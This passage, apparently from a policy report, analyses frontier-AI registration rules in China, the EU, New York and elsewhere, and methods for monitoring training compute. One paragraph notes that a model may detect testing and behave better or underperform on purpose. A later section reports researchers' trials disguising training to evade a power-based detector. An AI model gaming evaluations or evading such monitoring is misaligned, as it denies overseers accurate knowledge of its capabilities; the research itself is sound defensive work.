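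The general-purpose thresholds fail more clearly with biological models. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, yet a model that designs proteins or viruses might be more useful to a weapon maker than a chatbot a thousand times its size. This is why the American order and the 2024 register design had a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. In the EU, a lower threshold would not be enough by itself, because a model that produces only protein sequences does not generate language, images or video. The general-purpose thresholds also catch models that are unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen, such as the video generators on Epoch's list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo.

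### Measuring capability directly

A capability threshold would avoid these problems if someone could measure it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines one by both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, but notes that not everyone uses the term this way. For a register, a definition based on capability alone is better, because safeguards can fail and the government would want to know about the model regardless.

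Suppose the line is "able to help an untrained person attack a hospital's computers". Testers would have to:

1. describe the attack, including who carries it out and where they would normally get stuck;
2. choose tests of the difficult steps, such as breaking into a simulated network, or compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine (an "uplift study");
3. decide in advance what result counts as crossing the line;
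4. give the model good tools and enough time, so that it does its best.

Each step in setting a capability threshold is open to dispute. Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), and that the lack of agreed descriptions of the threats is an obstacle (1.06). They agreed less strongly with basing thresholds on uplift studies (0.61), which are closer to real life than a list of questions but need many volunteers.

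The fourth step is difficult because a model that fails a task once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt, or after an outsider builds better software around it. A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of money. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose. Failing a test therefore proves much less than passing it, which is a problem for a legal threshold that would exempt models for failing. Training compute has the advantage, rarely mentioned by its critics, that a model cannot change it by behaving differently, although the developer can lie about it.

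If only models above a capability threshold have to register, someone must first test every model to find out which ones those are. Hugging Face hosts far too many models to test them all, and most could not hurt anyone.

### Compute as a first filter

The usual approach is to use compute to select models for closer examination, and test results to determine what happens to them. Erben and colleagues defend this for the EU, as Heim and Koessler did before them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty along similar lines, under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, as well as their developers' information security and governance.

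Most of the surveyed experts seem to have held some version of this view. On average, they agreed that compute should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable (1.20) and, less strongly, that it could identify systems needing further scrutiny (0.68). But the statement that some thresholds should use training compute averaged only 0.28, and no other statement divided the experts more. The survey took place in September and October 2024, before most of today's reasoning models existed, and Schuett and colleagues call its results suggestive rather than authoritative.

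Respondents from companies were slightly against using compute as a filter (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). This is not surprising, since companies would have to complete the paperwork. The company respondents were also less worried about the limits of capability tests, so they may have thought that better tests were available. Anthropic's position fits this explanation. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reports that the company wants capability thresholds to trigger testing, with an exemption for smaller developers. The firm agrees with this structure but thinks AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. The surveyed experts also opposed leaving thresholds to companies, rejecting this more firmly than any other statement (−1.43).

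Some critics oppose using compute even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a single number favours some technical approaches over others, which the AI Act was originally meant to avoid. Both criticisms are strong against a threshold used to decide how dangerous a model is, but weaker against one used to decide whether a developer must submit a form, because a mistake then wastes only a few days' work.

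Wrongly excluding a model is more serious than wrongly including one. If the threshold wrongly covers a video generator, the developer can contest it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends that the Commission provide a quick way to do so. But nobody tests a distilled model that falls below the threshold, and nobody has a reason to complain. Regulators therefore need another way to cover such models. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if officials hear about them from another source.

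### Covering developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to their yearly spending on AI research, which avoids much of this. Regulators would not have to decide how much of a teacher's compute a distilled model inherits, or whether this month's update is a new model. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, concede that frequent updates have made it difficult to tell when a model is new. Accountants also have long experience of checking a company's accounts, which change more slowly than its models. Developer-focused rules were already among the options for the EU in early 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

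Spending is a better test than revenue because a company has to spend money to build a frontier model but does not have to sell anything. Larkspur, with $5 billion from investors, would exceed a spending threshold from its first year. A spending test works less well when the danger comes from a small group. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to write malware, or a laboratory that trains a small biology model, may spend almost nothing by industry standards.

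California and New York combine the two approaches in the narrowest way, imposing the heaviest duties only on developers with both a model above the compute line and revenue above $500 million. For a register, it would make more sense to require either a model above the compute line or a high level of research spending. A company that spent enough would register whatever it was building, and a smaller one would register any model above the compute line, including the lower line for biology. Some large companies would have to register even though their AI research has nothing to do with frontier models, but they could probably explain that in a paragraph.

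## Where registration has become law

By December 2026, three authorities ran compulsory registration schemes that cover at least some frontier AI. China's internet regulator registers services, the European Commission registers models, and New York State registers companies. The table also includes China's older algorithm filing system and the EU's database of high-risk systems, because people often mistake them for registers of frontier models.

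| Scheme | What the entry covers | When | Contents | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | A recommendation or similar algorithm in a public service | Within ten working days of launch | Type of algorithm, field of use, self-assessment | Summary and filing number | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension of updates |
| China, generative AI filing | A chatbot or similar service open to the public | In practice, before launch | Safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules | Names of service and company, date | Suspension, or blocking of a foreign service |
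| EU, notification | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the test, or of knowing the model will | Evidence that the model meets the test | A list of models, without trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU, high-risk database | An AI system for a sensitive use, such as recruitment | Before sale, from December 2027 | Provider, purpose, countries where it is on sale | Most of the entry | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
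| New York, disclosure statement | A large frontier developer | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | A list of companies | $1,000 a day, and possibly more |

### China: services open to the public

Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to register online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any popular app. Companies send a registration form to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has 30 working days to issue a registration number. They must then display the number to users.

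Generative AI has had a more demanding procedure since August 2023. The company applies to the provincial branch of the CAC, which examines the application and passes it to the national office. The application includes a safety self-assessment, the terms of service, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions used to test the model. Officials call this a filing too, but companies wait for clearance before they open a service, which makes it much closer to a licence than a register entry. Baidu and several rivals released their chatbots to the general public on 31 August 2023, as soon as they had been cleared.

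The tests reflect the officials' concerns. A technical standard from early 2024, which became a national standard the following year, lists 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violation of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Its staff draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so that a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

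A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or slanted remarks, but it would not be for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The main aim is plainly content control, and the filing would be poorly suited to catching a model that answers political questions acceptably but hacks into power stations.

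The CAC's public list of accepted generative AI services had 302 entries at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025. Epoch AI could find only 33 models worldwide above 10²⁵ FLOP that summer, so most of the Chinese entries must be for fairly modest models. The rules set no compute threshold and exempt anyone who offers no service to the public in China. The provider of a small model with a large audience therefore has to file, but a company that trains a huge model only for research or for its own staff does not.

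China has solved one problem that the 2024 registry design left open: how to trace products built on a registered model. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model must complete a lighter local registration and tell users which filed model the app runs on. By the end of 2024, 105 apps had completed this registration. If officials found a fault in a filed model, they could trace the apps that inherited it. A rule for Heron's thousands of derivatives would need to make the same tracing possible.

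### The European Union: notice to the Commission

The EU scheme is closest to what the scientists had in mind. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider (roughly, a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the legal test or "it becomes known that it will be met".

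Under the second half of that sentence, the two weeks can start before training does. Larkspur plans to train Heron 2 with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over about 87 days. That is fifteen times the EU's compute line, so Heron 2 would cross the line on the sixth day of training. But Larkspur knows its compute budget when it books the cluster, probably months earlier, and the two weeks start then. The Commission would therefore hear of Heron 2 before training began, whereas under the 2024 registry design a government would hear shortly before release.

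Staying under the compute threshold does not by itself exempt a developer from the law. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended articles, in which the threshold is still only a proxy for capability. The provider of a smaller but equally capable model therefore has the same duty to give notice, but it would first have to recognise that its model is that capable, and it has little reason to check carefully.

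The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. A video generator is the obvious candidate for this exception. Unless the argument convinces the European Commission, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. For the models behind AI agents, autonomy and tool use can be decisive under Commission guidance. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

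The notice can be short because it only has to contain evidence that the model meets the test. The provider records how it trained and tested the model, and the results, in a technical file that it keeps up to date and hands over on request. Someone who broke into the Commission's computers would therefore find less worth stealing than under the 2024 design, in which the government would hold everything. But officials who never ask for the file know little more than the model's name and size.

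The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. The article sets no date for the first list, and it protects trade secrets. A developer could argue that the existence of an unannounced model is a trade secret. If the Commission agreed, the public would still not learn of the model until the developer chose to announce it.

### What Brussels can do with a notice

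The AI Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

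The Commission played down the change. Its AI Office, the department in charge, had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 and planned to continue them, keeping its formal powers in reserve. It soon used the mildest of those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Brussels, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative and read the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

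It is too early to say how well companies comply with the notification duty, but compliance with a related duty gives a hint. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for these summaries and reported a preliminary count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). If the count is right, about a third of the models that should have had a summary lacked one in the first week of enforcement. Missing notifications are harder for outsiders to spot than missing summaries, because only the Commission knows which notifications it has received.

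Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the end of July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is a reasonable number for a few dozen models, but less adequate if each developer has several hundred employees working on safety, and even less so if the number of models above the threshold grows as Epoch AI expects. To make up for what it can't inspect, the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

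After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of it from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The duty to notify models had applied to OpenAI for almost a year by then, but even with perfect compliance, the Commission would have learnt only that the models existed, not what they did in July.

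The EU's database of high-risk systems will instead record uses of AI in sensitive decisions such as hiring, lending and marking exams. The public will be able to read most of it, but not the entries on policing and migration. If a recruitment firm built a tool on Heron, the firm would register the tool, and the entry would show where it was on sale and what it was for, but not much about Heron. Registration is also delayed, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as machinery.

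### New York: a register of companies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, forbids large frontier developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

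Officials and journalists call this registration, and it is, but what the company registers is itself. The statement contains:

- every name under which the company does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- three people who can answer the state's questions.

For a private company, "owners" means everyone who holds at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. A listed company names only those who hold at least 50%, and usually no one does. The statement contains nothing about models, so Larkspur could train Heron 3, 4 and 5 without amending it, as long as the company's owners, offices and telephone contacts stayed the same.

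Other parts of the Act require some of the information that the statement leaves out. Whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Together, these documents would give an official a fair picture of Larkspur's products. But neither the statement nor the reports have to include training compute, model size or training data, which were central to the 2024 registry design, and the public report is not due until the model is released.

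The Act also lets the office that runs the register decide what else the statement must contain and adopt rules that require further reporting. The office could ask for a list of models next year without new legislation, though companies would probably challenge a rule that expanded the statement from contact details to detailed technical information.

That office is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a former general counsel of a software company, whom Hochul appointed as deputy director, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). On 10 November 2026, Hochul opened the registration portal and announced a research centre at Binghamton University. The centre is to evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety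 plans, and the state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers. The companies on the register will jointly fund the office, which partly addresses the worry that a government will collect forms without paying anyone to read them.

The penalty for not filing is small. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, after giving notice and holding a hearing. A year without filing would cost Larkspur $365,000. If its revenue were $600 million, that would be 0.06% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be about fifty times as large. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives much higher figures, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can seek those amounts in court when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, among other failures. It is unclear whether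 this includes the disclosure statement, since the Act sets a separate penalty for that. A state spokesperson declined to say how the state would enforce the Act. The attorney general, Letitia James, set up an AI unit a week after the portal opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so the question may soon be tested.

The large developers will probably register, because the form takes an afternoon and being absent from a public list of registered companies would be embarrassing. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the Act for a year, then expressed support a month after Hochul signed it.

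Some developers do not have to file. The revenue test excludes Larkspur while it has no sales. Universities in New York are exempt for academic research. A bank that fine-tuned an open-weight copy of Heron has enough revenue to meet the test, but it would almost certainly not have to file either, because the Act defines a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself used or intends to use.

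### Washington: from reports to invitations

President Biden's order of October 2023 required American developers to report on very large training runs, including planned ones. This requirement lasted a little under fifteen months and was closer to the Beijing wording than anything New York has enacted. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly notices from any company that was doing such training or expected to within six months. Officials would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

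The department never made the rule final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later signed another directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Biden's reporting requirement was easy to reverse because he had imposed it without a vote in Congress, using an old defence statute that lets a president collect information from industry. Trump could end the reports without Congress too, and a later president could restore them just as easily.

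The voluntary framework for testing before release, which another presidential order created in June 2026, replaced these reports. It can give the government more information than a register would, since an evaluator with access to Heron can learn things that Larkspur might leave out of its own form. But officials see only the models that developers offer them. A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law or explaining why, and there is no register that would show its absence. 張 notes that, as of 4 November 2026, the current Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems.

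One US bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code and weights on request. Developers that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These requirements go well beyond registration. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

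The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into passing its own. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the state's portal opened in November 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes state legislatures as full of AI bills while Congress does little, though governors concede that the federal government could do more than they can.

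Congress could still override the state laws. A judge might well leave the register alone, since a list of owners and telephone numbers is hard to describe as an obstacle to innovation, but a broad federal statute could override it anyway. The RAISE Act lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of the state's. It has no such provision for registration, presumably because there was no federal register.

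New York is also the only state with a frontier law of this type to require registration, at least as far as the core provisions of those laws go. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds independent audits from 2027.

### Other countries

Of the countries that don't require registration, South Korea comes closest to doing so. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce the risks, and to send the results to the science ministry. The ministry will learn about a model when it receives this report, so the requirement works as a register of sorts, but there is no public list. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives the ministry a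 contact when a developer has no local office. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom has no register. Its AI Security Institute probably knows more about frontier models than any other government body because companies let it test them. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that calls for businesses to cooperate with the government but has no filing requirement or fines. A Canadian bill that would have regulated "high-impact" systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

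India briefly went further than any of them. In March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. India has relied on voluntary guidelines since. The episode weakly supports the claim that registration wins political support more easily than licensing, although India didn't try a register after dropping the permission requirement.

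### How close these come to the Oxford and Beijing wording

The Oxford statement, as IDAIS published it, calls for registration to cover a model's "creation, sale or use". EU law covers creation and sale well. Its legal test is capability, as the signatories wanted, and the duty to give notice can begin before training. New York's Act covers all three with "develop, deploy, or operate", but the form it requires does not mention the model. China's system covers only services to the public and is not based on capability.

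None of these laws requires ordinary users to register, which is reasonable. Their coverage of "open-source copies and derivatives" is weaker. The EU requires notification of open-weight models above its threshold, as it does for any other model, but hardly anyone who modifies one will use enough compute to become a provider. New York leaves modifiers out almost entirely. China is stricter than either, but only if the derivative is used in a service offered to the public. None of these laws covers copies on private computers, and it is hard to imagine a register that could.

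The Beijing signatories wanted training runs registered as well as models, and the revoked US reporting requirement came closest to that. The EU now offers a partial substitute, since a notice sent when a developer books its chips is close to a notice of a training run. The signatories also expected registration to give governments "levers" over dangerous models. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The CAC can suspend a Chinese service or have a foreign one blocked, though it tests for the wrong dangers. DIGIT has no such powers and can only bill developers.

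Both groups said they wanted a register for visibility. New York's public list will consist mainly of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others, all of them already well known. The Commission should learn more, because developers should notify it of models before release, but its scheme depends on a developer intending to sell something in Europe. A company that kept its model for internal use could have the most capable model in the world and appear on none of the three registers. Suppose Larkspur trains Heron in Texas with its investors' money, sells nothing, and keeps the model for its own engineers. It would not have to register in New York, because it has no revenue, or in China, because it offers no service there. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model or a system on the market, so Larkspur could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission either.

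## Monitoring computing power, in proposal and in law

Even if Larkspur kept Heron off every register, officials who tracked large data centres could ring the company and ask what it was doing. This is the main argument for compute monitoring, and presumably why the Oxford signatories asked for it as well as registration.

### Why the machines are easier to follow than the models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes earlier research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large cluster is detectable because it gives off heat and needs its own power lines. Computing power is excludable because suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and there are few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the factories that make them depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Computing power is quantifiable because anyone who knows the number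 and type of chips can calculate how much training they could do. A finished model has none of these properties, since it fits on a few hard drives and a thief can copy it in hours.

All three advantages are weaker than they sound. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and Chinese firms make theirs, so Nvidia's customer list does not cover everyone with a large cluster. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach a given ability with smaller clusters. Monitoring large buildings does not help enforce very low thresholds, such as the 10²¹ FLOP that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed for a treaty, because a single server with eight modern chips passes that in under four days.

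Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which is called distributed training. Ordinary training needs all the chips to exchange results constantly, which favours one building with very fast cables. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone and exchange updates only occasionally, so slower links between distant buildings are enough. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could exempt a data centre whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. They concede that progress in distributed training undermines this exemption, because several exempt sites might together train a large model.

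When developers rent computing power, the owner of the data center may not know what they are training, so a list of owners would not identify those developers.

These weaknesses matter less if a government only wants to know who is building the most powerful current models, and the Oxford request makes the most sense for that purpose.

### What a monthly or quarterly report would show

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster performs

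100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A government could ask a developer what computing hardware it owns or what that hardware is doing. Ownership changes slowly. Nobody installs 100,000 chips, trains a model and sells the chips within a few weeks, so a quarterly list of clusters would miss very little. Use changes much faster, so if developers report only what a cluster is doing on the reporting date, officials learn of a training run only if it is under way that day. The table gives the chance that a run starting on a random date will be under way on a reporting date.

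| Size of run | Time on this cluster | Chance with a monthly date | Chance with a quarterly date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 10% | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 95% | 32% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 87 days | 100% | 95% |

A form that covered everything since the previous report would leave no gaps, but officials would receive it late. With monthly reports, a developer that started training a model just after one report could reach 10²⁶ FLOP a day or so before the next. With quarterly reports, it could train three such models in a row before officials heard about the first.

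Requiring developers to report their plans works better than requiring more frequent reports. The quarterly notices that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered plans for the next six months, so a developer would have had to report a 29-day run well before it began. Officials would still have needed another source to learn of a run that a dishonest developer left out.

### Reports, customer checks and sales records

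The simplest way to monitor computing power is to require the owners of large clusters to report them. Officials then know where each cluster is, who owns it and how much it could compute, but not who rents it. An owner can also avoid reporting by building a cluster below the threshold. Larkspur's rented cluster has a capacity of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, half the threshold in the American order of 2023, but it can train a model with well over 10²⁶ FLOP in 87 days. To cover every cluster that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days at 40% of its rated speed, a government would have to set the threshold at about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

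Cloud companies can identify who is using their chips. Banks have long had to check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version for large-scale computing, in which the provider verifies the customer's identity, its ultimate owners, its key staff and the stated purpose of the work. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the provider also count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips in the example takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come after two weeks of training on the full cluster.

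The provider can do all this without looking at the customer's code or data, but the count can miss training or mistake other work for it. A customer can divide its work among three providers, each of which records only a third. A popular chatbot also uses millions of chip-hours to answer questions, so a high total does not prove that anyone is training a model. A developer with its own data centre has no provider to check it. The checks therefore work best when providers send their totals to one office to add up, and when data-centre owners report separately.

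Each sale leaves paperwork as a chip passes from its designer to a factory, a packaging firm, a server maker and finally a buyer. A US rule from January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), requires chip factories to vet new customers and improves reporting on those that might divert chips. Such records can show the maximum number of chips a company or country could have bought legally, but they provide little information about where the chips are now. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

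### Looking for chips and buildings

Timing a chip's replies to messages can help to prove where it is. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Several landmarks can narrow the area further. The chip must sign its replies with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it.

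Delays in cables and equipment make the chip seem further away than it is, so the method locates it only roughly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds that the method cannot detect a diversion in transit, because the chip is switched off in its box. The method also does not show what the chip computes.

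*5G CATS* (2026) calls these timed messages the state of the art and reports that CSET considers combining them with physical inspection the most feasible approach. The paper's own design uses mobile-phone signals and a separate security chip that can act against a device outside its permitted region. Ordinary location checks only report the result to an exporter or regulator, who must decide how to respond.

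Satellite images of data centers show construction, cooling equipment and new electrical substations, and researchers at Epoch AI already use them with planning documents to estimate the size of large sites. The images cannot show whether the chips have arrived, who rents them, or whether they are being used to train a model or serve customers.

Electricity use narrows this down. If each chip in the example needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts. An official who saw a new 140-megawatt load could estimate the number of chips and from that the possible FLOP, though the estimate depends on guessing the chip generation correctly. Training tends to keep consumption high for weeks, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies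 the idea to undeclared computing, monitoring from the power grid rather than inside the building. Sites that generate their own power would be harder to find this way, and industrial users such as factories also draw large, steady loads.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Regulators need this figure before they accuse anyone. A country might have hundreds of data centres doing ordinary work for each one with a secret training run, so even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms.

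### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on this approach for AI. A developer might correctly declare a training run in one building but leave out a run in another. Location checks, energy data and sales records help to show whether a declaration is complete, while checking that it is correct requires evidence from the machines themselves. Baker and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, as a treaty that states have notoriously violated.

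The Venice signatories expected such checks to combine independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on the chips. When they signed, most of this existed only as designs such as Shavit's, but researchers have since tested some of the parts.

The most detailed results come from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings covered 17 AI models, both in training and in use, and 25 non-AI tasks. A statistical classifier then sorted the recordings into training, use of a model, and other computing. It was right 97% of the time, including on models that were not in the recordings it learnt from. Training stands out largely because the chip uses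 power in a distinctive pattern when it updates the model's weights.

The chip's own sensors can supply similar evidence, and Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari had already used them to detect training. But the operator controls the software that reads those sensors and could send false readings. An inspector's probe avoids this problem, though it requires access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

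Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to evade their own detector by disguising training in four ways, which produced another 680 recordings. They tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, for the hardest one. They then added a rule designed for that case, which raised the figure to at least 98%. A new disguise would presumably reduce detection again until someone wrote a rule for it.

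Disguising the training, though, reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. If a large cluster slowed by the same proportion, the 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, giving officials more time to notice it by other means.

These are good results for a laboratory test, but the method is still far from a working inspection system. The researchers measured one chip running models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, whereas frontier training splits a much larger model across many thousands of chips. A day contains 17,280 five-second recordings, so even 97% accuracy would mean more than 500 mistakes per chip per day. An inspector could average over many recordings, but this helps only if the mistakes are random, and a legitimate program that looks like training in one recording will probably look like training in others.

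*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is closer to what an inspector would do. It uses the same type of chip and measurement to check what an operator has declared, with recordings of training concealed within the declared work of serving customers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a different route and checks the data that enters and leaves a cluster:

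1. The inspector's equipment captures all traffic in and out, and turns it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
2. The equipment records the time of each hash.
3. When the inspector later asks about some period, the operator shows that the declared work accounts for exactly that traffic.

If everything matches, the inspector can conclude that the cluster did no undeclared work. The method does not require the inspector to trust the operator's chips or the operator to install the inspector's. But it depends on the inspector finding every cable, and it does not show whether the declared work was permitted.

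These methods are good enough for modest uses, such as deciding which of several declared data centres to inspect more closely, but no government could base a treaty on any of them today.

### What governments have required for safety

President Biden's order of October 2023 contained the clearest duty to report computing power. Anyone who acquired, developed or owned a large enough cluster had to tell the federal government of its existence, location and computing capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with very fast internal connections, which is exactly the capacity of the 100,000 chips in the example. The Commerce rule proposed in September 2024 kept that figure but raised the minimum connection speed. The duty and the proposed rule both ended with the order in January 2025, and no federal rule since then has required a company to report a cluster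 in the United States for AI safety reasons.

A separate Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not cover domestic customers. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump had already called for the identity checks in a January 2021 order, so they did not depend on Biden's order alone, but his second administration has concentrated on exports instead.

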